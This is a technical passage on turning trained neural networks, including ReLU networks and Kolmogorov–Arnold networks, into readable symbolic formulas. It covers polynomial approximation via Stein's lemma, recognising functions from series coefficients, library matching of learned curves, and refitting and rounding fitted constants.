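$$f(x)=c+\sum_i v_i\,\phi(y_i),\qquad y_i=b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}x_j,$$

with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The slope of the best linear approximation in $x_j$ is then the covariance of $x_j$ with $f(x)$. Stein's lemma turns this covariance into an average of the activation function's slope:

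$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(x_j,\phi(y_i)\big)=\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,y_i)\,E[\phi'(y_i)]=w_{ij}\,E[\phi'(y_i)].$$

Adding up the units gives the slope of the whole approximation,

$$\beta_j=\sum_i v_i\,w_{ij}\,E[\phi'(y_i)].$$

A first-degree Taylor polynomial has the same form but uses the slope $\phi'$ at a single point. Here the slope is an average over all the pre-activations that occur, so the kink in ReLU is not a problem. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, so its average is the probability that the pre-activation is positive. The expression for $\beta_j$ also holds for correlated inputs, with the averages taken over their joint distribution.

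Applying the lemma twice gives the quadratic part:

$$\frac12\sum_{j,k}H_{jk}\,x_jx_k,\qquad H_{jk}=\sum_i v_i\,w_{ij}w_{ik}\,E[\phi''(y_i)].$$

For ReLU, $E[\phi''(y_i)]$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at zero, so units that often cross their kink contribute most. Belrose and Rigg prove a more general theorem that reduces the averages needed for any degree to integrals over one variable. (Their printed formula for the quadratic case multiplies two quantities that should be added.)

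For a single ReLU unit whose pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, the results are

$$0.399+0.5y\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.199+0.5y+0.199y^2.$$

The line explains 73 per cent of the variance in the unit's output, and the quadratic explains 97 per cent. The fit is worse for rare inputs; at $y=-3$, for example, the quadratic gives 0.49 instead of 0.

Stein's lemma does not hold exactly for inputs drawn uniformly from a bounded box, because they are not Gaussian. A pre-activation that sums many independent inputs with similar weights is still often close to Gaussian. When the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from the closed-form coefficients and adjusting them on samples from the real distribution.

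### Handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg approximated a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit. At the end of training, the quadratics scored over 95 per cent. This is a close fit, but a quadratic scores 97 per cent on even a single centred ReLU unit, so the result is weak evidence that training produced an especially simple function.

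Belrose and Rigg computed the coefficients of these quadratics in closed form for independent Gaussian inputs, then adjusted them on samples from the mixture. The exact calculation for the mixture would have required a table of about 95 billion numbers, too large for the graphics card.

The changes during training are more informative. Both the linear and quadratic approximations improved for the first few hundred steps. The linear approximation began to get sharply worse between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic one hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned mostly linear features and then quadratic ones. The early improvement disappeared when they instead compared the predicted probabilities of the digits.

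They also checked whether the network itself relies on the features in the approximation. The linear approximation has ten outputs, so it responds to at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. They removed these directions from the test images, strongest first, and ran the original network on what remained. Its accuracy fell along with that of the approximations. It was below 50 per cent with four directions removed and close to chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the network relies on those directions, though a comparison with ten random directions would make it stronger.

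### Too many terms to read

Even an accurate polynomial can be too long to read term by term. The quadratics for the digit network have about 308,500 terms per output, and cubics would have about 81 million. Dropping small coefficients one at a time may not help if the network spreads each feature over hundreds of pixels.

Belrose and Rigg therefore rewrite the quadratic part using the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $H$:

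$$\sum_{j,k}H_{jk}\,x_jx_k=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector $e_i$ defines a weighted sum of the inputs, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that sum's square. For example, $x_1x_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. With 784 inputs there are at most 784 squares, and a few of them may account for most of the result. Because each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, one can display it as an image. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, before the network began to overfit.

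This makes a quadratic readable as a few pictures, but cubics have no equally simple decomposition. Storage is also a problem, because an approximation of degree $n$ needs an array whose size is the number of units times the $n$-th power of the number of inputs. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for networks with tens of thousands of inputs. If the best quadratic fits such a network badly, their method alone can explain little about it.

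## How is a polynomial or series recognised as a known function?

A short polynomial may be the final answer or the start of a familiar function's series, and one can often tell which from its coefficients. When a network contains learned curves instead of polynomials, one has to compare their shapes with a library of named functions.

### Ratios of coefficients

For a polynomial $a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots$, we divide each coefficient by the one before it. An overall factor cancels, so the ratios depend only on the kind of function and on the scale $k$ of its input.

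| Function | Ratio of coefficients |
|---|---|
| $e^{kx}$ | $a_{n+1}/a_n=k/(n+1)$ |
| Geometric series, $1/(1-kx)$ | $a_{n+1}/a_n=k$ |
| Power, $(1+kx)^p$ | $a_{n+1}/a_n=k(p-n)/(n+1)$ |
| $\sin kx$ (odd powers only), $\cos kx$ (even powers only) | $a_{n+2}/a_n=-k^2/\big((n+1)(n+2)\big)$ |

Multiplying each ratio of successive coefficients, $a_{n+1}/a_n$, by $n+1$ helps distinguish exponentials, geometric series and powers. The product is constant for an exponential, takes the values $k, 2k, 3k, \ldots$ for a geometric series, and follows a different linear pattern in $n$ for most powers. Sine and cosine series lack every second term, and their remaining terms alternate in sign. Series for sinh and cosh have the same missing terms, but their signs don't alternate.

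Suppose a simplified network gives

$$1.000+0.998x+0.503x^2+0.161x^3.$$

The ratios are 0.998, 0.504 and 0.320. Multiplying them by 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.998, 1.008 and 0.960. All three are close to 1, which suggests the function is $e^x$.

Four coefficients can't prove that the function is $e^x$. The power $(1+x/100)^{100}$ starts with 1, 1, 0.495 and 0.162, which fits about as well, and it stays within 0.014 of $e^x$ on $[-1,1]$. The exponential is the better choice because it is simpler. The final check should compare $e^x$ with the network itself rather than with the cubic. At $x=1$ the cubic gives 2.662 and $e^x$ gives 2.718, and most of that gap comes from the terms the cubic leaves out.

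The test also requires Taylor coefficients, which differ from the coefficients of a polynomial fitted to a whole interval. One remedy is to fit a higher degree than necessary and use only the first few coefficients. For example, the truncated Chebyshev series of degree 5 for $e^x$ begins $1.000+1.000x+0.499x^2+0.166x^3$, close to the Taylor coefficients $1$, $1$, $1/2$ and $1/6$.

### Why the high coefficients are unreliable

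Fitting a higher degree works only if the values are nearly free of noise. On an interval $[-r,r]$, the term $a_nx^n$ contributes at most $|a_n|r^n$. If $r$ is small, even a large error in $a_n$ hardly changes the curve, so the data can't determine $a_n$ accurately. The table shows the standard error of the highest coefficient in a least-squares fit to 100 evenly spread measurements of $e^x$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01.

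| Degree | True coefficient | Error on $[-1,1]$ | Error on $[-0.5,0.5]$ | Error on $[-0.1,0.1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.2 | 130 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.8 | 2,600 |

On $[-1,1]$ the cubic coefficient is usable, but the error in the fifth-degree coefficient is three times its value. On $[-0.1,0.1]$ all three coefficients are meaningless.

Computing the coefficients from the network's weights avoids this problem, but the network's small errors can then strongly affect the coefficients. In the worked example, the ripple $0.002\sin(9x)$ adds $-0.243x^3$ to the Taylor series about zero, which is larger in magnitude than the cubic term of $e^x$. Deleting negligible terms before reading the coefficients is therefore important. *KAN 2.0* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which adding $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon)$ changes a function by at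 most $\varepsilon$ but can change its second derivative by $1/\varepsilon$.

### Padé approximants

A Padé approximant is a ratio of two polynomials whose own series agrees with a given series for as many terms as possible. If the numerator has degree $m$ and the denominator degree $n$, the ratio can usually match every coefficient up to degree $m+n$. For the sine, set

$$\frac{x+px^3}{1+qx^2}=x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\dots$$

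and multiply both sides by the denominator. Comparing the $x^3$ terms gives $p=q-\tfrac16$, and comparing the $x^5$ terms gives $0=\tfrac1{120}-\tfrac q6$. Hence $q=\tfrac1{20}$ and $p=-\tfrac7{60}$, and the approximant is

$$\frac{x(60-7x^2)}{60+3x^2}.$$

Such ratios help most with functions that have singularities, because the denominator can be zero where the function is singular. The same method turns the first three terms of the tanh series into $x(15+x^2)/(15+6x^2)$. At $x=2$, this ratio gives 0.974, close to the true value of 0.964, while the three terms add up to 3.6. Its denominator is zero at $\pm1.58i$, close to the true singularities at $\pm1.57i$.

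Gao and colleagues found that trained networks can contain ratios like these for sines and exponentials. One can recognise such a ratio by expanding it as a series and applying the ratio test. The ratio for the sine matches the sine's own series up to $x^5$, but its next term is $-0.00042x^7$ instead of $-0.00020x^7$.

### Rival formulas for the sine

On $[-1,1]$, several short formulas are almost indistinguishable from $\sin x$. The last column gives the number of measurements needed to prefer the true formula about 98 per cent of the time, when the noise has standard deviation 0.01.

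| Rival of $\sin x$ | Worst-case error | Root-mean-square error | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x-x^3/6$ | 0.0081 | 0.0025 | 260 |
| $0.9981x-0.1576x^3$ (refitted) | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 17,000 |
| $x(60-7x^2)/(60+3x^2)$ | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 590,000 |

A hundred points with this much noise therefore aren't enough to choose reliably between any of these formulas. The Taylor cubic is the easiest to rule out, but refitting its two constants makes this about 65 times harder. The choice has to be based on simplicity, theory, or measurements from a wider interval.

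### Squares and products

Some polynomials are expansions of short expressions. Completing the square turns the worked example's $0.25x^2+0.24x$ into $0.25(x+0.48)^2-0.0576$. The result is longer, so the rewrite is worthwhile only if the shift of 0.48 represents something, such as the rest position of a spring.

Products of two brackets are more useful to find. The polynomial $a+bx_1+cx_2+dx_1x_2$, with $d\ne0$, factors into two brackets exactly when $ad=bc$. For $5.98+2.01x_1+3.02x_2+0.99x_1x_2$, the values of $ad$ and $bc$ are close, at 5.92 and 6.07, which suggests $(x_1+3)(x_2+2)$.

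A perfect square can reduce several inputs to one. In

$$1+x_1+x_2+0.5x_1^2+x_1x_2+0.5x_2^2,$$

the quadratic part is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$. With $z=x_1+x_2$ the polynomial becomes $1+z+z^2/2$, and the ratio test then suggests $e^{x_1+x_2}$.

### Networks made of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, need recognition by shape. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put a trainable curve $\phi_{ji}$ on each connection, and each unit simply adds the results:

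$$x'_j=\sum_i\phi_{ji}(x_i).$$

Each curve combines a fixed smooth function with a spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly. The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues use more layers and assume that most scientific formulas have a smooth version.

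*KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* uses the running example $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$, which needs only three curves: a sine for $x$, a square for $y$ and an exponential for their sum. Training starts with five hidden units and penalises large curves and activity spread over many connections. Pruning then deletes every unit whose strongest incoming or outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01, which leaves one hidden unit and the three curves.

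Even a small KAN can represent a simple operation in a form that is hard to recognise. *KAN 2.0* trained one on $xy$ and found that it used the identity $xy=\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big)/4$, which was far from obvious in the diagram. The paper therefore added units that multiply.

### Matching a curve to a library

The standard procedure handles each curve separately.

1. Run the data through the network and record the curve's inputs and outputs.
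2. For each library function $f$, fit $a\,f(bx+c)+d$ to these points. A grid search finds $b$ and $c$, and linear regression finds $a$ and $d$.
3. Rank the functions by $R^2$, the share of the curve's variance that the match explains.
4. Replace the curve by the chosen function and train the remaining constants further.

A tutorial for the KAN software, *Example 4*, shows how much the ranking depends on training. The numbers in brackets are $R^2$.

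| Curve | True function | Best match after 20 training steps | Best match after 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $x$ | sine | sine (0.998) | sine (0.99999) |
| On $y$ | square | cosh (0.991), then square (0.989) | square (0.9999997), then cosh (0.99999) |
| On their sum | exponential | sine (0.9996); exponential tenth (0.991) | exponential (0.999999), then tanh (0.9999) |

After the first 20 steps, the network's test error was 0.13, and two of the three matches were wrong. After 20 more, the error was 0.005 and all three matches were right. Replacing the curves and retraining then reduced the error to about $3\times10^{-11}$, which is strong evidence for an exact formula. When cosh was forced onto $y$, the error stayed at 0.0013. This test works only on data without noise, because noise keeps the error of even the true formula well above zero.

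Near-ties are inevitable because the constants are free. For small $b$,

$$\frac{2}{b^2}\big(\cosh(bx)-1\big)=x^2+\frac{b^2x^4}{12}+\dots,$$

so a stretched cosh can imitate a parabola as closely as one likes. The cosine pair in the worked example does the same. A shifted cosh can also pass for an exponential, since $\cosh(x+10)$ is practically $\tfrac12e^{x+10}$ on $[-1,1]$. When the tutorial matched a curve trained on $e^x$, the $R^2$ values of exp and cosh agreed to 14 decimals.

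A short interval also makes different functions fit almost equally well. For $\sin(\pi x)$ on $[-0.1,0.1]$, the tutorial gives an $R^2$ of 0.99999 for the sine and 0.99998 for a straight line. It attributes the closeness partly to noise, but the interval alone explains it, because the code adds the same set of noise values at every input, which only shifts the learned curve up or down.

### Trading fit against simplicity

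Since $R^2$ alone often can't decide, many programs also reward simplicity. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, choose the function with the lowest value of

$$\text{mean squared error}\times5^{\Theta},$$

where $\Theta$ is a complexity that they assign to each library function by hand. Each extra point of complexity must therefore reduce the squared error at least fivefold.

For example, suppose a learned curve follows $\sin x$ on $[-1,1]$ with a root-mean-square error of 0.01. The mean squared error is about 0.0001 for the sine and 0.00067 for the best straight line, a factor of 6.7. The sine wins if its complexity, which somebody has to choose, is set one point higher than the line's, but loses if it is set two points higher.

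*KAN 2.0* also ranks matches by both fit and simplicity. For a pendulum, it ranked the right functions first, with a cosine for the potential energy, $1-\cos q$, and a quadratic for the kinetic energy. It failed on the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, which the paper gives as $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$, because no single function in its library has this form. Coefficient ratios could have identified it. With $s=v^2$, the first term has the series $1+\tfrac12s+\tfrac38s^2+\tfrac5{16}s^3+\dots$. The ratios of successive coefficients, $c_{n+1}/c_n$, multiplied by $n+1$, are ½, 1½ and 2½, which is the linear pattern of the power $(1-s)^{-1/2}$.

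Another option is to restrict the library, which requires knowing in advance which functions to expect. In the software's reference manual, *kan package*, the program mistakes the square for cosh and the exponential for arctan when it uses the full library. When limited to sine, square and exponential, it identifies all three correctly, although the correct matches have slightly lower $R^2$ values than the wrong ones. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) instead deliberately sets a minimum $R^2$ that admits approximate forms, so its formulas are better read as descriptions of trends than as recovered laws.

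### How one wrong match spreads

A small error in an early curve can grow in a later one. In $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$, the exponent reaches 2, where the exponential's slope is about 7.4. If the match for $y^2$ is off by 0.005 there, the output is off by about 0.037. Further training then adjusts the other constants to compensate. If the outer curve is still a spline, training also changes its shape, and the exponential may no longer be its best match.

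Sometimes a learned curve has no correct match among known functions. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports a KAN that fitted $\sin(x+y^2)$ fairly well although none of its curves resembled a sine or a square. Adding gates that switch off connections revealed $x$ and $y^2$ in the first layer, but the sine remained spread over two further layers. This could be avoided only when the network's depth was also learned during training.

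### Testing each match inside the network

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, judge a match by its effect on the whole network. Their greedy method replaces the most important remaining curve with a library function, trains the whole network for 100 steps and measures the error on held-out data. It then restores the network and tries the next function. After testing the whole library, it keeps the best function and moves on to the next curve. With 25 functions, this takes 2,500 training steps per curve.

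Gated matching pursuit, a version that needs less computation, gives every connection a weighted mixture of all 25 functions from the start. Training adjusts the weights and gradually cuts each mixture to five candidates, and the greedy method then tests only those.

Sovrano and colleagues compared these methods with separate matching on ten physics formulas, varying network width, penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds. The greedy method had the lowest median test error on seven formulas. In the best case, it cut the median squared error from 9.49 to 0.021. Separate matching did best on the other three, but only when the networks built their curves from bell-shaped functions instead of splines. The gated version produced no usable runs on some formulas, probably because it discarded candidates before their weights had settled.

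All methods ran with the reward for simplicity switched off, because a hand-assigned score could favour a simpler but wrong function in a near-tie. The comparison is limited because the greedy method used much more computation, and because the main measure was prediction error, which can be low even when a method has not found the original formula.

### Choosing functions during training

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, avoid the separate matching step. Each curve starts as a sum of named functions, Chebyshev polynomials, sine and cosine waves, and a spline. Every part has a gate that training can close. The network minimises

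$$\tfrac12\log(\text{mean squared error})+\beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples, $k$ is the expected number of constants in use and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A named function costs one constant and a spline costs 15. With $\beta=1$ and 800 samples, a named function has to lower the squared error by about 0.8 per cent to be worth keeping, and a spline by about 12 per cent.

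They tested the method on four real data sets. The last column gives the share of active curves that a single library function matches with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9999. In each cell, the first number is for an ordinary KAN and the second for the new method.

| Data | Constants | Test $R^2$ | Curves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 450 → 104 | 0.911 → 0.912 | 10.5% → 22.4% |
| Concrete strength | 6,720 → 76 | 0.915 → 0.894 | 0% → 77.8% |
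| Power plant output | 375 → 37 | 0.932 → 0.937 | 0% → 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 450 → 61 | 0.696 → 0.682 | 0% → 19.4% |

With ordinary KANs, separate matching seldom meets this standard on real data. The new networks are far smaller and only slightly less accurate, but the matching score is somewhat biased towards them because they are built from similar functions. The concrete network still has 61 active curves, so the combined formula is long even if each curve is readable.

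The new method made more plausible predictions about concrete, which normally gains strength with age. It predicted a marked decline in strength at some point for 8.8 per cent of recipes, compared with 63.5 per cent for the ordinary KAN.

On ten standard test formulas with three network designs each, the ordinary KAN was accurate to within 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, and the new method was in 23. Both failed on $2\sin x\cos y$ with the smallest design, which has no hidden units. In the other cases, the new method fell furthest behind on $\sin(x^2)\cos x-1$, where its median $R^2$ dropped to 0.80 with the largest design. In a simulated food chain with chaotic population swings, the penalty at $\beta=1$ raised the error of one-step predictions from 0.00005 to 0.00027. The error was still small, but the typical model no longer behaved chaotically in the long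 run.

The spline is a fallback when the library lacks the right function. Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$ from the library and trained networks on $\sin(x)/x$. In three of five runs, a spline learned the missing $1/x$ almost exactly, which the splines of an ordinary KAN never did.

### Splitting the problem first

KAN-SR limits the spread of errors by avoiding deep networks. It first fits an ordinary network to the data and uses it to test whether the problem splits into smaller ones. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages of two inputs, a function that is a sum of separate parts satisfies

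$$f(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,m_2)+f(m_1,x_2)-f(m_1,m_2),$$

and a product satisfies $f(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1,m_2)\,f(m_1,x_2)/f(m_1,m_2)$. The program also looks for symmetries. If adding the same number to both inputs changes nothing, for example, only their difference matters. It then fits each smaller problem with a single layer of curves, which it adds or multiplies, and matches each curve to the library. If that fails, it can transform the output, for instance by taking its logarithm, and try again.

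Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tested KAN-SR on formulas from the Feynman lectures on physics, with realistic input ranges. The table gives the percentage of formulas recovered by KAN-SR and by PySR, a widely used search program.

| Method and data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-SR | 93.3 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| PySR | 60.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs added | 86.7 | 55.0 | 10.0 |
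| PySR, irrelevant inputs added | 20.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| KAN-SR, 10% noise | 53.3 | 25.0 | 4.0 |

KAN-SR's lead is large, especially when the data include irrelevant inputs. But the PySR figures come from an earlier paper, and Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez tuned their complexity values by experiment, which may have favoured KAN-SR on these formulas. They also note that KAN-SR often fails when a formula does not reduce to single layers and library functions.

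Their last test was a simulated fermentation with 2 per cent noise, in which the biomass $X$ grows on a nutrient $S$. The true growth rate and the recovered one were

$$\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}.$$

The recovered formula predicts the process well but lacks the factor through which crowding slows growth. In these simulations the nutrient runs out before $X$ exceeds about 6.7, so $X+121.87$ varies by only about 5 per cent, and replacing it with a constant barely changes the predictions.

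## Why refit after simplifying, and how are constants rounded?

Deleting a term or substituting a named function shortens the formula but keeps the constants from the longer one. These are usually no longer the best choice, because with different constants the remaining terms can make up for part of what is missing.

### How much the constants shift

Write the formula as a sum of terms $\phi_j$ that will stay and one term $\psi$ that will go:

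$$f(x)=\sum_j c_j\,\phi_j(x)+d\,\psi(x).$$

Let angle brackets denote an average over the sampling interval. Refitting means choosing new coefficients $a_j$ that minimise $\langle(f-\sum_j a_j\phi_j)^2\rangle$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $a_j$ to zero gives

$$\sum_k\langle\phi_j\phi_k\rangle\,a_k=\langle\phi_j f\rangle.$$

Substituting the formula for $f$ and solving gives

$$a=c+d\,G^{-1}h,\qquad G_{jk}=\langle\phi_j\phi_k\rangle,\quad h_j=\langle\phi_j\psi\rangle.$$

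The vector $G^{-1}h$ contains the coefficients that make the remaining terms best approximate $\psi$. The same result holds for measured data, with averages over the data points, provided that the old coefficients were already the least-squares ones. If training stopped before reaching them, refitting also corrects that error.

With a single remaining term, the coefficient shifts by $d\langle\phi\psi\rangle/\langle\phi^2\rangle$, and the mean squared error after refitting is

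$$d^2\langle\psi^2\rangle(1-\rho^2),\qquad \rho=\frac{\langle\phi\psi\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle\phi^2\rangle\langle\psi^2\rangle}}.$$

On an interval centred on zero, $x^3$ and $x$ have $\rho^2=0.84$, so refitting the linear coefficient after deleting a cubic term removes 84 per cent of the squared error caused by the deletion.

The position and width of the interval matter a great deal. Take $3+2x+0.01x^2$ and delete the quadratic term:

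| Interval | Refitted line | Worst-case error before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | $3.0033+2x$ | 0.010 | 0.0067 |
| $[9,11]$ | $2.0033+2.2x$ | 1.21 | 0.0067 |
| $[9.9,10.1]$ | $2.0000+2.2x$ | 1.02 | 0.00007 |

Far from zero, $x^2$ is almost a straight line, so the linear part of the formula can reproduce nearly all of it. On a short interval this is true of any smooth term. The fit is then excellent, but the constants have changed from 3 to 2 and from 2 to 2.2. A reader who took them for a rest position and a speed would get both wrong.

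Coefficients can also shift a lot when the remaining terms resemble one another. On $[-0.5,0.5]$, $x^3$ is close to $6(x-\sin x)$. If a formula also contains $x$ and $\sin x$, deleting $0.01x^3$ and refitting therefore moves their coefficients by about 0.06 in opposite directions, six times the deleted coefficient.

### Solving for the constants

Coefficients that multiply whole terms are easy to refit. Put the values of the terms at the data points into the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ and the target values into a vector $y$. The best coefficients $\alpha$ then solve

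$$\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi\,\alpha=\Phi^{\mathsf T}y.$$

This takes one calculation and always finds the global minimum.

Constants inside functions, such as $b$ and $c$ in $a\sin(bx+c)$, need an iterative search. The usual choice is the Levenberg–Marquardt method. It replaces the formula by its linear approximation around the current constants $\beta$ and solves for a step $\delta$:

$$\big(J^{\mathsf T}J+\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(J^{\mathsf T}J)\big)\,\delta=J^{\mathsf T}\big(y-g(\beta)\big).$$

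Here $g(\beta)$ contains the formula's current outputs, and $J$ contains their derivatives with respect to each constant. If the step lowers the error, the program accepts it and reduces the damping $\lambda$. Otherwise, it increases $\lambda$ and tries a shorter step. With little damping this is the Gauss–Newton method, which is fast near a solution, and with heavy damping it resembles gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps. *Semiparametric modeling of autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems with applications* (2009) explains that Marquardt added the diagonal matrix, which allows larger steps in directions where the gradient is small.

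Fitting $e^{kx}$ to the values of $e^{0.5x}$ at $x=0$, 1 and 2 shows why the damping matters. Starting from $k=0.4$, two undamped steps bring $k$ to 0.510 and then 0.5001. Starting from $k=-2$, the first undamped step overshoots to $k=13.5$, where the formula gives about 480 billion at $x=2$ instead of 2.7. The step is still too long with $\lambda=1$, but $\lambda=10$ gives $k=-0.6$ and lowers the error.

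Even with damping, a search can end in a poor local minimum if it starts from the wrong value. Suppose the data follow $\sin(9x)$ on $[-1,1]$ and the formula is $\sin(\omega x)$. A downhill search from $\omega=6$ reaches 9, but one from $\omega=4$ ends near 0.3, where the sine is almost a straight line and removes only 6 per cent of the squared error. Anyone who saw only that second result would conclude that the sine was the wrong function.

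Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, refitted the constants in candidates that a formula-search program had discarded across 129 problems. On average, 22 per cent of these candidates would have beaten the best formula at the time if the program had fitted their constants better. In the worst case, 66 per cent would have.

Their method solves for the outer coefficients exactly at every step, so $a\sin(bx+c)$ needs a search over two constants instead of three. It also starts from several sets of constants, chosen to produce different outputs because different constants can give the same function, as with $\sin x$ and $\sin(x+2\pi)$. Four methods were compared on 200 promising candidates. A standard optimiser with a single start fitted far worse than the best of the four in 70 per cent of cases. This fell to 54.5 per cent with several starts and to 9.5 per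 cent with their method, which took a median of 0.57 seconds per formula instead of 0.16.

A simplified network has an advantage here because its old constants are usually a good starting point. The risk returns when the recognition step introduces a new function whose constants have no old values to start from. It is then worth running the fit from several starting points. Each run can be short. Aldeia cites work by Burlacu in which about ten iterations were enough.

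### Data or network, each time or at the end

One can refit to the original data or to the network's outputs. The network can supply unlimited noise-free points anywhere in the sampling interval, but its errors are systematic, so more points do not average them out. In the worked example, refitting to the network gave a linear coefficient of 0.239, which is off by 0.0013 if the true value is 0.24. A fit to 100 measurements on $[-1,1]$ with noise of 0.01 gives that coefficient a standard error of 0.0017, and a fit to 10,000 reduces it to 0.00017. The data are therefore about as good as the network with 100 measurements and clearly better with 10,000.

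The choice between refitting to the network's outputs and refitting to the data also depends on the goal. If the goal is to explain the network, the refit should use its outputs, because refitting to the data could hide the network's mistakes. If the goal is to recover a law, the final refit should use the data, but the network's outputs are still useful in earlier rounds, where noise in the data would make it harder to see how much error each simplification causes.

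Refitting only at the end is cheaper, but, as in the small example, it can keep terms that could go. For linear coefficients there is a shortcut. If the current coefficients are the least-squares ones, deleting term $j$ and refitting all the others raises the mean squared error by exactly

$$\frac{c_j^2}{(G^{-1})_{jj}},$$

where $G$ now includes every term. One matrix inversion therefore gives the cost of every possible deletion, refitting included. Constants inside functions have no such shortcut, so a program may have to refit them only after it has picked a few candidates.

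### When is 0.4998 one half?

A fitted constant has a standard error $s$, which describes how far it would typically vary if someone repeated the measurements. For a linear coefficient and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, $s^2=\sigma^2\big[(\Phi^{\mathsf T}\Phi)^{-1}\big]_{jj}$. Fixing the coefficient $\hat c$ at a rounder value $r$ and refitting the others raises the sum of squared errors by

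$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\hat c-r}{s}\right)^2.$$

Rounding a fitted constant $\hat c$ to $r$ is compatible with the data if $r$ lies within about two standard errors of $\hat c$. If the standard error $s$ is 0.001, 0.4998 can be rounded to ½. If $s=0.00002$, the gap is ten standard errors, so either the constant is not ½ or the coefficient has absorbed part of a term missing from the formula.

Compatible values are not necessarily correct, though. With $s=0.001$, the value 3.1413 is compatible with $\pi$, but also with 22/7 and every other number between 3.1393 and 3.1433. Choosing $\pi$ requires other evidence, such as a circle or an oscillation in the problem.

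A long list of candidates makes accidental matches likely. Between 0 and 1, including 1 but not 0, 32 fractions have denominators of at most 10. If $s=0.001$, each covers a window 0.004 wide, so an arbitrary constant in that range has a 13 per cent chance of matching one. With denominators up to 100 there are 3,044 fractions, and an arbitrary constant matches about 12 of them on average. If denominators are limited to 10 but multiples of $\pi$, $e$, $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$ are also allowed, a constant near 1 has about 0.4 accidental matches on average. A formula with five such constants would have about two accidental matches.

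*Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026) describes a search for mathematical identities that computes a number to about 16 digits, the full precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, and looks for formulas with the same value. Even at this precision, rounding errors produce false matches, so each match has to pass further tests with more digits, at other points and by symbolic algebra. A constant fitted to measurements may have only three reliable digits, so the safest list of candidate values is short and written down before the fit.

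Constants should also be rounded one at a time, with a refit after each. On $[9,11]$, rounding a slope from 2.21 to 2.2 lowers the output by about 0.1. Refitting the intercept by raising it 0.1 reduces the error to at most 0.01.

### SMILE

SMILE, the method that Montazerin and colleagues published in September 2026, combines pruning, refitting and rounding in one program.

1. **Scan the data.** The program fits a straight line to $\log|y|$ against $\log|x_k|$ for each input. If all the fits are similarly good, the formula is probably a product of powers, and the program trains one network on $y$, or on $1/y$ if that looks simpler. If one input fits much worse, the program holds it nearly constant, learns the rest of the formula, and then trains a second network on what remains.
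2. **Train.** The network has one or two hidden layers, each with the five elementary units introduced at the start. Every connection and unit has a gate $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. A penalty proportional to $2\sigma-\sigma^2$ pulls gates shut, strongly when they are nearly closed and hardly at all when they are nearly open.
3. **Prune.** The program closes gates greedily until any further closure would reduce $R^2$ by more than 0.01.
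4. **Refit.** It adjusts all remaining constants to the training data by least squares.
5. **Round.** It replaces a constant $c$ by a simple value $r$ if, for every data point,

$$|c-r|\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}(r,x)\right|<0.001.$$

The rounding rule is based on the mean value theorem, which bounds the change in output by $|c-r|$ times the steepest slope between $r$ and $c$. To save time, the program uses only the slope at $r$. This is exact for a coefficient that multiplies a whole term, but it can be badly wrong for a constant inside a function. In the worked example's pair, $50-50\cos(cx)$ with $c=0.1$, the slope at $c=0$ is zero for every $x$. The estimated change from rounding 0.1 to 0 would therefore be zero, even though the rounding removes the pair's contribution of about $0.25x^2$. Evaluating the formula at both values and subtracting would avoid this problem with little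 extra computation.

The fixed limit also doesn't depend on how noisy the data are. For $cx$ on $[-1,1]$, 10,000 measurements with noise of 0.1 give a standard error of 0.0017 in $c$. More than half of fits would then differ from the true constant by over 0.001, and the rule would leave the fitted value unrounded.

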